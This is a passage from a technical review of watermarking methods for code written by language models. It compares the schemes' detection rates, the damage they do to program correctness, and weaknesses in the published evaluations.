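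But Tsur and colleagues didn't run the programs. They judged code by its cross-entropy, which measures how probable the marked tokens are under the original model. A wrong operator can be fairly probable, so a good cross-entropy doesn't show that the code works. Even a distortion-free scheme needs a pass-rate test, as the Gumbel-max losses on APPS show.

HeavyWater leaves little evidence in very short factual answers. On questions that test recall of facts, it averaged 1.6 on the −log₁₀ p scale, equivalent to a p-value of about 1 in 40. On questions about concepts, it averaged 0.3, or about 1 in 2, which is what unmarked text would give. Solving the transport problem at every step slowed generation by about 30%, about as much as SynthID-Text did, while a green list or Gumbel-max sampling slowed it by about 10%.

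### Redrawing and grouping tokens

*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes STA-1, a much simpler distortion-free watermark. The sampler draws a token from the model's unchanged distribution and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the sampler draws once more and keeps the second token, whatever its colour. This is unbiased when averaged over colourings. For a token with probability p and a vocabulary that is half green, the first draw adds the token to the text with probability p/2. The first draw is red half the time, and the second draw then picks the token with probability p, which adds another p/2 and brings the total to p.

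This procedure is equivalent to a single layer of SynthID-Text's tournament with two candidates, so it has the same green share. The next table compares the schemes on the 50/50 and 99/1 pairs. It uses a plain count for the first three schemes, the usual score for Gumbel-max sampling, and the typical token pairs described above for SimplexWater.

| Scheme | Tokens for an average z-score of 4, 50/50 pairs | Same, 99/1 pairs | Average chance of the 1% token |
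|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, bias 2 | 110 | 13,800 | 2.3% |
| SSG, bias 2 | 28 | 3,450 | 3.5% |
| STA-1 | 256 | 163,000 | 1% |
| SimplexWater | 64 | 40,000 | 1% |
| Gumbel-max | 64 | 6,900 | 1% |

In the table, SimplexWater matches Gumbel-max sampling on the 50/50 pairs but needs almost six times as much text on those where one token is nearly certain. Scores with a wide range matter most where one token dominates.

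The key can also act on groups of tokens. In *AUTOMARK*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had AI agents invent and test distortion-free watermarks, and the agents submitted 52 schemes. One of their ideas was to mark classes of tokens, such as synonyms. The key influences which class comes next, and the sampler draws a word from that class using the model's own probabilities. Swapping a word for a synonym leaves the mark intact. But the choice within a class carries no mark, so grouping can only reduce the available entropy. If "grey" and "overcast" shared a class in the weather example, the entropy of the choice would fall from 1.49 bits to 0.72. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the idea on answers to everyday questions and report no results on code or other low-entropy text.

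Most of the agents' schemes kept Gumbel-max sampling, which maximises detectability according to an earlier proof that Gloaguen and colleagues cite. HeavyWater's better results suggest that the proof rests on different assumptions about the detector.

### Marking the whole output

All of these schemes apply the key one token at a time. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) describes SeqMark, a scheme that marks a complete sentence or program instead. Le, Ritter and Goyal argue that token-level schemes underuse the entropy of the whole output because they follow a single path through it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a whole output has no entropy beyond that of its steps. Marking whole outputs does have another advantage, because each program counts as one piece of evidence,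 which its forced tokens can't dilute.

SeqMark builds on SemStamp, an older scheme for watermarking sentences. An encoder model turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers that gives a direction in space), and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Random planes cut the space into regions, and the key makes some regions green. The language model generates candidates for each sentence until one falls in a green region or it runs out of attempts. The detector checks whether the sentences in a text fall in green regions more often than they would by chance.

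This works well for an open-ended story. But good translations of one German sentence all mean nearly the same thing, so their vectors cluster in one region, which Le and colleagues call region collapse. If the region is red, the software has to accept a bad translation or leave a good one unmarked. If it is green, the mark provides no evidence, because unmarked translations land there too. Le and colleagues drew 100 good translations per setting and found an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between the vectors, where 1 means the same direction. That is an angle of about 14 degrees, and a random plane separates two vectors that close about 8% of the time. With three planes, two such translations share a region 78% of the time.

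To remove what the answers have in common, SeqMark samples 50 likely outputs for the prompt, averages their vectors, and subtracts this average from each candidate's vector before checking its region. The resulting vectors point in many directions instead of nearly the same one. The subtraction lowered the average similarity to 0.01, and with three planes, two translations share a region about 13% of the time.

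Le and colleagues tested SeqMark on German-to-English translation of sentences and paragraphs, one-sentence summaries of news articles, and Python code from MBPP. SeqMark's F1 score for detection was 77% on sentence translation, compared with 66% for SemStamp, and 90% on summaries, compared with 60%. Its translations scored 87.1 on an automatic quality measure, and unmarked translations scored 87.4. On paragraphs of eight to ten sentences, SeqMark detected every marked text at a 1% false-positive rate, while SemStamp detected 30% and an ordinary green list 11%.

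The code test used CodeLlama-7B and 500 problems. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming the test contained as many human-written programs as watermarked ones.

| Scheme | pass@1 | Marked programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 33.8% | – | – |
| Green list | 15.0% | 31.0% | 4% |
| SWEET | 33.2% | 62.3% | 16% |
| STA-1 | 34.0% | 21.6% | 17% |
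| SemStamp | 34.2% | 71.8% | 36% |
| SeqMark | 33.6% | 86.0% | 27% |

SeqMark had the best F1 score, 80.7% against 70.2% for SWEET, with almost no loss of working programs. But the schemes ran at very different false-positive rates, which an F1 score doesn't show. SeqMark wrongly flagged about one human program in four. Its detector makes only one yes-or-no check per program, so if a quarter of the regions are green, a quarter of unmarked programs will land in one and be flagged. The detector has no threshold that could lower this rate.

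Pooling solves the problem when many programs come from the same source. In groups of 30 programs, SeqMark separated marked from human code perfectly. The 500 problems made only about 16 such groups, but the result is as expected from the rates in the table. STA-1 scored an AUROC of 0.545 on the same groups, close to guessing. The comparison with SWEET is unusable because SWEET's pooled precision, recall and F1 score are identical to those in another table.

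Detection with SeqMark requires the model, the original prompt and the same 50 samples that the generator drew, though 10 to 20 samples worked almost as well on translation. A faster version trains a small network to predict the average vector from the prompt, but Le and colleagues tried it only on translation, where the F1 score fell from 80% to 71%. Because SeqMark deliberately sends similar outputs to different regions, a light rewrite could move a marked program out of its green region. Le and colleagues warn of this for paraphrasing, and renaming variables might have the same effect.

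SeqMark also depends on the model generating different programs for the same prompt. If the model writes the same short function every time, all 50 samples have the same vector, so subtracting the average leaves no differences to spread out, and resampling produces the same function again.

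## Does knowing the language's syntax help?

The entropy-aware detectors need the language model, and preferably the prompt, to find the uncertain tokens. A detector can identify keywords, brackets and operators from the code alone, so several schemes use the programming language's syntax to decide where to put the mark and how strong to make it.

### Are the uncertain tokens the dangerous ones?

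Kim and colleagues measured the highest average entropy in keywords. They object that SWEET's rule therefore interferes with the choice of keywords such as `if` or `return`, which control the program's logic.

However, by their own count, SWEET with an entropy threshold of 0.9 would mark about 55 tokens in a HumanEval+ solution of average length, and fewer than one of them would be a keyword. That threshold also excludes choices between just two tokens, so SWEET can bias a choice between `True` and `False` only if the model gives some probability to other tokens too.

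Lee and colleagues sorted the tokens that SWEET marked in StarCoder's HumanEval programs and found many more keywords. As they raised the threshold, the share of keywords grew from 12% to 20%, and the share of names from 26% to 63%. The two research groups used different models and split code differently, which may explain the gap. In both counts, most of the marked tokens were not keywords.

Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, found that names and literals (numbers and quoted text) have higher entropy on average than syntax tokens taken together. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because brackets and whitespace are far more common than keywords and lower the average for syntax. An entropy threshold therefore avoids most syntax tokens. The remaining question is whether to add a separate rule to protect the rest, since one wrong colon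 can stop a program from running.

### How STONE works

STONE does not watermark tokens that are keywords, whitespace, types, delimiters or operators. For Python, the exempt tokens include all 35 keywords, 11 types such as `int` and `list`, and every bracket, comma and colon. The Java list also covers `String` and `Object`. This leaves names, numbers, quoted text and comments to carry the mark.

At each step the software draws a trial token from the model's unchanged distribution. If the trial token is syntax, the software draws again without adding bias. Otherwise it builds a green list from the preceding token, adds the bias to every green token and draws again. The detector skips all syntax tokens and applies the usual z-score formula to the rest.

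The trial draw protects a syntax token well when the alternatives are also syntax. If the model is choosing between `==` and `!=`, the trial token is always an operator, so the bias never applies. A near-certain bracket is almost as safe. The protection is weaker when syntax competes with a name. Suppose `return` and `total` each have a probability of 50%, and only `return` is green. Half of the trial draws give `total`, which turns on the bias towards `return`. With a bias strength of 2, the overall chance of `return` rises to 69%.

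Kim and colleagues published the scheme at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at a temperature of 1, with a bias of 1 on MBPP+ and 0.5 on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | pass@1, green list and EWD | pass@1, SWEET | pass@1, STONE | AUROC, green list | AUROC, EWD | AUROC, SWEET | AUROC, STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 49.9% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 0.831 | 0.965 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
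| HumanEval+ (Python) | 57.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% | 0.523 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 57.6% | 58.4% | 62.2% | 0.621 | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 38.7% | 41.3% | 44.5% | 0.546 | 0.646 | 0.580 | 0.721 |

Without a watermark, the model solved 57.1% of MBPP+ and 59.5% of HumanEval+. STONE did not lower the MBPP+ score and lowered the HumanEval+ score by 0.8 points. Kim and colleagues report an average relative gain in correctness over SWEET of 7.57%. In percentage points, the gain averages 3.8 and ranges from 1.3 on HumanEval+ to 6.9 on MBPP+. With Llama-3.1-8B, STONE again solved the most problems on both Python benchmarks, but EWD was slightly easier to detect on HumanEval+ (0.755 against 0.741).

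STONE's detector is also much faster than the entropy-aware ones. It took 4.6 seconds to check the HumanEval+ programs, compared with 34.7 for SWEET, 34.5 for EWD and 4.2 for the plain count. It needs the key, the list of syntax tokens and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but not the model or the prompt.

### Doubts about STONE's detection figures

STONE's published AUROC of 0.982 on MBPP+ is surprisingly high, given that the reference solutions average 40 tokens. If all 40 were free choices and green tokens always held exactly half of the probability, a bias of 1 would give an average z-score of 2.9 and an AUROC of about 0.99. STONE comes close to that ceiling even though most tokens in a program are forced and its detector ignores the syntax. The model's answers may have been longer than the reference solutions, but there is another possible explanation.

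*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, which proposes a competing scheme, reports three errors in STONE's published software. One setting produced the same green list at every step. With a fixed list, a program's score depends partly on whether its usual words happen to be green. Kim and colleagues compared marked code with human-written code, so a difference in vocabulary could have looked like a watermark. In their test of edited code, the AUROC for SWEET's MBPP+ programs fell to 0.359 after a commercial service refactored them. Losing the mark completely should leave the AUROC near 0.5, so this result also suggests that vocabulary affected the scores.

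The re-run with corrected software compared marked and unmarked code from a smaller Qwen model on HumanEval+. At a bias of 2, the AUROC was 0.869, and the detector caught 42.8% of marked programs at a false-positive rate of 1%. At Kim and colleagues' bias of 0.5, the AUROC was about 0.64, compared with their 0.777. One of the corrections removed the trial draw, so the generator biased every token and only the detector skipped syntax. The re-run therefore tests STONE's detector rather than the whole scheme, and it includes no pass rates.

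### What the STEM score adds together

Kim and colleagues also propose a combined score called STEM, a weighted sum of three quantities. Correctness is the pass rate, detectability is the AUROC, and imperceptibility measures how little the watermark changes the code's perplexity. Perplexity describes how surprising a text is to a language model, with lower values for more predictable text. If PPL stands for perplexity, then:

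imperceptibility = 1 − |PPL of marked code − PPL of unmarked code| / PPL of unmarked code

With equal weights, STONE scores (0.571 + 0.982 + 0.990) / 3 = 0.848 on MBPP+, and SWEET scores 0.787. Kim and colleagues tried 66 combinations of weights, and STONE came first in 91% to 98.5% of them, depending on the benchmark.

The score is hard to interpret, though, because code with no watermark gets 0.698 on HumanEval+, from an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect imperceptibility. The green list gets 0.694 there and STONE 0.781. Imperceptibility hardly separates the schemes, since it was at least 0.978 for all of them in the main tests except SWEET on Java. STEM also rates each scheme at a single bias strength, and Yu and colleagues point out that two schemes with similar STEM scores can behave quite differently when the operator changes the bias.

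### What is left to carry the mark

Exempting syntax tokens from the watermark still leaves many tokens that can break a program. In the HumanEval failure that Lee and colleagues describe, the green list steered the model from `sum` to `mean`. Both are function names, so STONE would have watermarked that position too. It would also watermark positions where the model could choose an undefined variable name or write 3 instead of 2 in `n % 2`.

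Many of the remaining tokens are also forced. The function that counts even values has 25 tokens in its body, and 10 of them are names or numbers. Only the first `total` and the first `n` are free choices of name. STONE also gets a little evidence where `n` competes with `not`, but none from the choice between `+=` and `=`. With a bias of 2 and equally likely options at each choice, its average z-score is about 0.28. An ordinary green list that counts all 25 tokens averages 0.30, and a detector that counted only the four free tokens would average 0.76. In this function, the evidence lost under the syntax rule roughly cancels the benefit of removing forced tokens.

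Longer programs make any of these watermarks easier to detect. In Lee and colleagues' tests, SWEET's AUROC reached 1 on HumanEval and MBPP once programs had more than 70 tokens, but StarCoder's answers averaged only 59 tokens on HumanEval and 49 on MBPP. Kim and colleagues warn that STONE's mark may be too sparse in code with few names and comments, such as obfuscated scripts. They also warn that someone who knows the method could weaken the mark by renaming every variable and deleting the comments.

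Test suites don't measure how marking names affects readability. *PromptMark*, which gets part of its signal from the first letters of names, found that names chosen under strict green-list rules often looked forced and made the code harder to read.

Much of the signal that published tests attribute to code may come from comments and explanations. In *Code Acrostic*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran each detector on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's full replies to the HumanEval problems, then again after deleting everything except the code.

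| Scheme | Whole reply flagged | Code alone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |

SWEET and EWD mostly detected the prose around the code. All the schemes used the same z-score threshold, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many unmarked programs it flagged, so part of each figure may be false alarms.

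Code Acrostic uses a table that anyone can compute in advance instead of measuring the model's uncertainty. For each token, the software counts which tokens follow it in a large body of text and calculates the entropy of those counts. Tokens with many possible successors go on a secret cue list. The generator biases only the token after a cue, and the detector scores only those positions, so it needs neither the model nor the prompt. The table depends only on the previous token, so it can't distinguish the first `total` from the last if both follow a space.

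At the main setting, code marked with Code Acrostic solved 51.2% of HumanEval, compared with 53.1% for unmarked code and 54.9% for SWEET. These differences of two to four points on 164 problems could be chance. Code Acrostic's AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.692 for SWEET and 0.750 for EWD. With the bias raised to 12, it detected 59.2% of marked programs, but the pass rate fell to 37.8%.

### Adding grammar to the scores

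A fixed list of syntax tokens ignores context. A comma may be the only possible next token in one place and an error in another. Grammar-guided schemes use the program so far to determine which tokens can come next.

*CodeIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a grammar signal to a watermark that carries a message of up to 20 bits, such as a number identifying the model's vendor. The key function takes the message, the preceding token and a candidate token and returns 0 or 1. Candidates with a 1 have 5 or 6 added to their scores, depending on the model. To read the message, the detector tries about a million possible messages and picks the one for which the function returns 1 on the most tokens in the text.

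A small neural network, trained separately for each programming language, predicts what type of token should come next, such as a name or a punctuation mark. Every token of that type gets a bonus of 3 or 4. In one example, the watermark alone would have continued `for i` with a colon, but the predictor led to the correct `in`.

The predictor can also cause errors, because language models and programming languages split text differently. A model may write `range` as `ran` followed by `ge`. After `for i in ran`, the predictor treats `ran` as a complete name and predicts a colon, so the program becomes `for i in ran:`.

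Guan and colleagues recovered the message from about 95% of programs across five programming languages. They generated 200 tokens per program and avoided HumanEval and MBPP because their programs are too short to hold a message. They judged quality by CodeBLEU, which compares a program's text and structure with a reference solution's without running the program. For Code Llama's Java, the score was 29.0 without a watermark, 23.4 with one, and 27.1 with both a watermark and the predictor. But adding the predictor lowered the score for DeepSeek Coder's Python from 18.4 to 13.6.

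Tests that ran the programs were much less favourable. Kim and colleagues found that code marked with CodeIP solved 9.3% of MBPP+, 1.8% of HumanEval+ and none of the C++ problems, although the AUROC was at least 0.945. A bonus of 5 multiplies a token's weight by about 150. The predictor's bonus of 3 multiplies it by about 20, regardless of the probability the language model gave the token, so it can favour a token that has the right type but is wrong for the program.

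The scheme of Yu and colleagues, called GDW for Grammar-Driven Watermark, uses an actual parser instead of a trained predictor. At each step the software adds a bias to a token only if it passes two checks:

1. The token is on the green list.
2. Appending it leaves at least one way to continue the program that the language's grammar allows.

Tokens that pass get the base bias if they are syntax and twice that if they are names or literals. The parser handles unfinished words, so after `return` it allows both a new token and a longer name such as `return_value`. Invalid tokens get no bias but can still be chosen, unlike in constrained decoding.

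Without running the parser, the detector rebuilds the green lists and computes a weighted z-score in which each name or literal counts twice as much as a syntax token.

The grammar check prevents the bias from favouring `of` in `for n of`, but it allows `!=` in place of `==` and an undefined name in place of a defined one, because these are all grammatical. GDW applies its strongest bias to names. Suppose `total` has a probability of 97% and the undefined name `count` 3%, and only `count` is green. An ordinary bias of 2 raises `count` to 19%. GDW with a base bias of 2 applies a bias of 4 to `count`, which raises it to 63%. Most model failures are wrong answers rather than syntax errors, so a parser guards against the less common kind.

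### SynMark's message and its syntax rule

*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) embeds an 8-bit message, enough to distinguish 256 model versions or groups of users. It splits the message into four two-bit pieces, and each token provides evidence about one piece. In earlier schemes, the preceding tokens determine which piece, so renaming a variable scrambles the assignment. SynMark instead trains a small network on pairs of programs that behave the same but differ in names or structure. The network learns to assign matching places in both programs to the same group, and the key links each group to a piece of the message.

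To write two bits, the software adds a bias of 4 to the scores of a little over half of the vocabulary, called the favoured set. It reduces the bias if the model's top choice is a keyword, an operator or whitespace outside that set and the best favoured token scores between 2 and 4 lower. The smaller bias leaves the top choice just ahead.

This preserves the order of the tokens, but not their probabilities. If two candidates' scores differ by 3, their probabilities are about 95% and 5%. The full bias would raise the unlikely one to 73%, and the reduced bias still raises it to about 50%. The rule therefore fully protects the program only if the software always picks the top token. If the gap is smaller than 2, SynMark applies the full bias to preserve the message, so a keyword with a close competitor gets no protection, which is the case that worried Kim and colleagues.

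Xu and colleagues tested the scheme on HumanEval, using the same 8-bit message for every method. XMark is a general multi-bit text watermark. Bit accuracy is the share of message bits the detector reads correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

| Scheme | OpenCoder-1.5B: bit accuracy, pass@1 | CodeLlama-7B: bit accuracy, pass@1 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B: bit accuracy, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | –, 40.2% | –, 22.0% | –, 34.8% |
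| XMark | 75.0%, 25.6% | 84.0%, 8.5% | 79.2%, 6.7% |
| CodeIP | 77.3%, 26.8% | 69.3%, 6.1% | 69.6%, 2.4% |
| SynMark | 80.3%, 37.0% | 88.5%, 19.7% | 87.0%, 27.0% |

SynMark scored 2 to 8 points lower than unmarked code, a far smaller loss than with the other schemes. Its eight-bit message is still unreliable. If bit errors were independent, the detector would read the whole message correctly in only 17% to 38% of programs. A short function may not have room for the message. The counting function has about 80 working versions, too few to encode 256 different messages. The detector also outputs a message for any text, so these results don't show whether it could tell marked code from unmarked code.

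Xu and colleagues replaced XMark's routing and fixed bias with SynMark's versions, which raised OpenCoder's pass rate from 25.6% to 37.0%. They changed both parts at once, so their comparison can't show how much the syntax rule contributes.

### Comparing schemes at equal strength

A scheme can look better than another just because its operator chose a weaker bias. Yu and colleagues therefore ran each scheme at many strengths and plotted detection against pass@1. They summarize the results with AUTC, the average detection score (F1) over the range of pass rates that every scheme reached. A higher AUTC means better detection for the same number of working programs. The table gives the HumanEval results with ordinary sampling.

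| Scheme | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B | StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDW | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.743 |
| CodeIP | 0.805 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| SWEET | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| EWD | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.712 |
| Green list | 0.745 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| STONE | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.681 |

GDW scores 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the better of the two entropy-aware schemes on each model, and it was also ahead in Java and Go. Yu and colleagues removed parts of GDW in a separate StarCoder2 test. Its score fell from 0.860 to 0.800 without the distinction between syntax and content, and to 0.817 without the grammar check. The parser slowed generation by about 10%.

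STONE comes last in all three columns, below the plain green list. Yu and colleagues suggest that it leaves too few tokens to mark. But none of the AUTC values in their tables falls below 0.666, even after edits that destroy most of the signal. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of two thirds when half the programs are marked. At the 1% false-positive rate they state, a useless detector would score about 0.02. This suggests that they instead picked the threshold with the best F1. If so, STONE's detector found almost no signal in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.869 in the corrected re-run. A fault in the set-up is at least as likely an explanation as a weakness in the scheme.

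The average also includes settings that no provider would choose. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it covers settings with pass rates from 39.0% down to 7.9%, and a scheme can get a good score from those at the low end.

Kim and colleagues' own sweep on HumanEval+ gave the opposite ranking. Several STONE settings combined a high pass rate with a high AUROC, and only one SWEET setting did. Each group found its own scheme ahead, so the advantage of syntax rules over entropy rules at equal strength is at best small and unsettled. It is much better established that detection takes less computation with syntax rules, because a detector like STONE's or Code Acrostic's needs only the code and the key.

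## Can tests or behaviour-preserving rewrites protect the code?

Syntax rules can't stop a watermark from favouring a token that is grammatical but wrong. Catching such an error requires checking what the program does. Some researchers run tests, either while they train the watermark or on each finished program. Others rewrite finished code by rules that should leave its behaviour unchanged.

### Training a watermark on test results

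In *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced CodeTracer, which uses a small neural network in place of the hash function that ordinarily chooses the green list. The network uses the last two tokens to determine whether to mark the next one and, if so, which half of the vocabulary is green. CodeTracer then adds a bias of 2 to the green tokens, as usual. The network has 118 million parameters and runs beside the code model, whose weights stay fixed. The detector reconstructs the network's choices by running it over the code, so it needs neither the code model nor the prompt.

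The network learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. For each programming problem, the code model and the network together write eight programs. The software scores the programs, compares each score with the average of the eight, and adjusts the network so that the choices behind the better programs become more likely. Training repeats this for 500 steps and takes at most a day on one graphics processor. The reward has three terms:

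- **Correctness:** 1 if the program passes all its tests, otherwise 0.
- **Detectability:** the z-score divided by 4, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.
- **Token choice:** for each marked position, +1 if the token is green and −1 if it is red. Unmarked positions get 0.

The last term gives the network feedback on which individual decisions worked, while the other two score only whole programs. Guo and colleagues later raised the penalty for a red token to between 2 and 5, so that the network marks only positions where it predicts success.

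The CodeTracer tests used OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open-weight code model. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 5%, and its two SWEET rows use different entropy thresholds.

| Scheme | HumanEval pass@1 | AUROC | True-positive rate | MBPP pass@1 | AUROC | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 65.42% | – | – | 43.35% | – | – |
| Green list | 58.05% | 0.702 | 20.7% | 39.66% | 0.764 | 27.8% |
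| EXP-EDIT | 59.29% | 0.665 | 25.6% | 40.16% | 0.512 | 10.6% |
| SWEET, more detectable | 60.46% | 0.762 | 27.4% | 39.64% | 0.772 | 24.8% |
| SWEET, more correct | 61.65% | 0.712 | 17.1% | 42.06% | 0.766 | 28.4% |
| CodeTracer | 62.65% | 0.777 | 32.3% | 42.10% | 0.784 | 31.6% |

CodeTracer did best among the marked versions, but it still scored 2.8 points below unmarked code on HumanEval and failed to detect two thirds of the marked programs. Its lead is also doubtful, because its training problems included HumanEval and MBPP, which were also the test benchmarks. SWEET had to estimate entropy from a short window of text, without the original model.

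Rewarding CodeTracer for passing tests during training may have done little to keep its programs correct. Guo and colleagues call the test result a hard constraint, but it is only one term in the reward sum. If the test and z-score terms have equal weight, a broken program with a z-score of 4 gets the same reward as a working one with a z-score of 0. A more detectable variant solved 60.8% of HumanEval with an AUROC of 0.830, and removing both whole-program rewards, including the one for passing tests, lowered its pass rate by only half a percentage point. CodeTracer probably keeps programs working mainly by learning which positions to leave unwatermarked.

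With a learned green list, a z-score of 4 also no longer guarantees a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. None of the three terms penalises a high z-score on unmarked code, so a network could score well in training by colouring green whatever the model was about to write anyway, which would give unmarked code a high z-score too. Guo and colleagues describe this problem with using ordinary language models as the network, and it is one reason they built a smaller one. An operator would still have to measure the false-positive rate on real unmarked code.

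Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWaRL*, train the code model itself, using a small set of added weights. There is no green list. A second network, the detector, learns to recognise the model's programs, and the code model earns a reward for being recognisable. The researchers regularly retrain the detector on the model's latest programs, so the two develop a shared signature. Each program's reward is:

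0.4 × detector's confidence + 0.6 × share of tests passed − a penalty for drifting from the original model

This formula gives partial credit to broken code. Suppose one program passes all its tests and the detector's confidence is 0.5, while another fails one test in ten and the confidence is 0.9. If we ignore the penalty, the working program scores 0.80 and the broken one 0.90.

SWaRL solved 58.2% of HumanEval, compared with 55.2% for the unmarked model and 42.0% for SWEET at a strong bias. On MBPP it solved 53.4%, compared with 52.5% for the unmarked model. SWaRL had an extra round of training on test results that the unmarked model didn't have, so these gains don't show that the watermark helps. A fairer comparison would give the unmarked model the same training with the correctness reward alone.

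On HumanEval, SWaRL's AUROC was 0.725, below SWEET's 0.798. On MBPP it was 0.908, about the same as SWEET's. Some of SWaRL's detection performance may not come from a watermark, because Javidnia and colleagues had already trained the detector to tell the unmarked model's programs from reference code before the reinforcement learning began. They don't report how well it did so. The signature survived rewriting fairly well, with SWaRL's AUROC on HumanEval falling only to 0.700 and 0.684 after two other models refactored the programs.

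### Having a model rewrite finished code

A watermark can also be added to an existing program. Fernandez and colleagues had language models rephrase correct solutions to 164 HumanEval and 974 MBPP problems while sampling with a watermark. Software then restored each function's original name, because the tests call it by that name.

Gumbel-max sampling gave the best trade-off between correctness and detection. SynthID-Text did well at moderate temperatures but failed at higher ones. The pass rates of the green list and SWEET fell fastest as the watermark grew stronger. No method combined a high pass rate with high detection. The table shows the results for Gumbel-max with four Llama models. "Detected" is the share of passing programs that the detector flagged at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

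| Model size (parameters) | Temperature 1.0: pass@1, detected | Temperature 1.2: pass@1, detected | Temperature 1.4: pass@1, detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59%, 1% | 44%, 7% | 16%, 29% |
| 3 billion | 81%, 1% | 73%, 5% | 53%, 13% |
| 8 billion | 92%, 3% | 89%, 11% | 71%, 29% |
| 70 billion | 92%, 0% | 92%, 0% | 90%, 0% |

Every input program worked before rewriting, and the 8-billion-parameter model broke 8% of them even at temperature 1. Rephrasing alone causes some of that damage, but the published figures don't separate it from the watermark's effect. The largest model kept 90% of the programs working at temperature 1.4 but left almost no detectable watermark, because it gave nearly all the probability to one token at each step. Fernandez and colleagues counted detections among the programs that still worked, which matters because broken rewrites are often repetitive and repetition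 inflates the detection score. At temperature 1.4, the detector flagged 72% of all the smallest model's rewrites but only 29% of the working ones. The researchers checked their false-positive rates on Wikipedia articles, and the rate on code could differ.

One successful rewrite of a function that tests for non-prime numbers changed `verdict` to `result`, `divisor` to `i` and `number` to `n`. The p-value, the chance that unmarked code would score as high, fell from 12% to 0.3%. Another rewrite, of a function that finds the path with the lowest total through a grid, used names such as `databaseOfDiscountedValues`. Its p-value was below 1 in 10 billion, but the program failed because the rewrite had replaced the requested row number with the size of the whole grid, so the loop ran past the last row.

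If tests exist, the software can retry until a rewrite passes, which takes 1.4 attempts on average at a pass rate of 71%. It takes more attempts to get a rewrite that both passes and carries a detectable mark. With the 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 1.4, about 21% of attempts meet both conditions, so the average is about five attempts. It rises to ten at temperature 1.2 and 36 at temperature 1. These averages are calculated as if every program were equally hard, but a very short function may have no rewrite that can carry the mark.

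With Gumbel-max, each retry also needs a new key or a reworded prompt, because otherwise it would produce the same rewrite. If the operator uses ten keys, the detector has to try all ten, which raises a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Retrying also requires tests, which often don't exist when a user asks for new code.

### Changing code by rule

A rule-based transformation replaces a piece of code with an equivalent one. In the function that counts even values, these two lines do the same thing:

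```python
total += 1
total = total + 1
```

A scheme can let the key decide which form appears. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* describes an early example, ACW, which has 45 rules that change nothing when applied a second time. ACW's detector applies each rule to the suspect code and, if the code stays the same, counts the rule as already applied. The fixed patterns limit how much information the code can carry and, according to *RoCoMark* (2026), make the mark easier to target and remove.

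*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the pattern less predictable. A parser, which analyses the structure of code, first finds every place where one of the rules could apply in either direction. Each place, called an anchor point, has a state of 1 if its code is in the transformed form and 0 if it is in the original form. Variable names provide more anchor points, because the software can add an underscore, capitalise the first letter or attach a suffix.

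The software then turns the message into a sequence of bits with some redundancy, so that the detector can correct small errors. In the main test, a 2-bit message becomes four bits, such as 0101 for 01. Each row of a secret table, the parity-check matrix, corresponds to one of these bits and selects several anchor points. The software must transform an odd number of them if the bit is 1, or an even number if it is 0. For example, if a row selects two anchor points and its bit is 1, the software must transform either one, but not both. Further conditions on groups of neighbouring anchor points narrow the options. The software picks one of the remaining solutions at random, so the same message can produce different code.

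The detector parses the code, reads the states and checks them against the table. It does this separately for structure and names, and it flags the program if either set of states fits. On code from GPT-4 and StarCoder, it caught 99.2% of marked programs on average. It also flagged about 3% of the unmarked programs that GPT-4 wrote for HumanEval, and none of them when Nie and colleagues required both sets to fit.

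| Code | Pass rate before marking | After MATRIX | After SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, APPS | 68.01% | 67.87% | – |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 82.32% | 82.32% | – |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 71.28% | 71.28% | – |
| StarCoder, HumanEval | 35.98% | 35.98% | 33.54% |
| StarCoder, MBPP | 50.40% | 50.40% | 42.80% |

MATRIX thus does far less measurable damage than biasing tokens, and its detector needs no language model. But short programs have few anchor points, and only 70 of GPT-4's HumanEval programs could hold a 4-bit sequence. When a program has too few, the software inserts a fixed code that identifies only the organisation.

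MATRIX's detector may rely more on the transformed names than on the parity conditions. Unmarked code with random states would satisfy four parity conditions about 6% of the time. The actual false-positive rate is lower, probably because the detector treats code without any transformed anchor points as unmarked, and ordinary Python rarely contains the transformed names. In one published example, MATRIX changed `n` to `N` and `factorial` to `Factorial_val`. Python programmers usually reserve an initial capital for classes and constants, so a reviewer would notice these names and might change them. Random renaming alone left detection above 95%, because the structural marks survived. When GPT-4o rewrote the programs, detection fell to 54% on HumanEval and 51% on MBPP.

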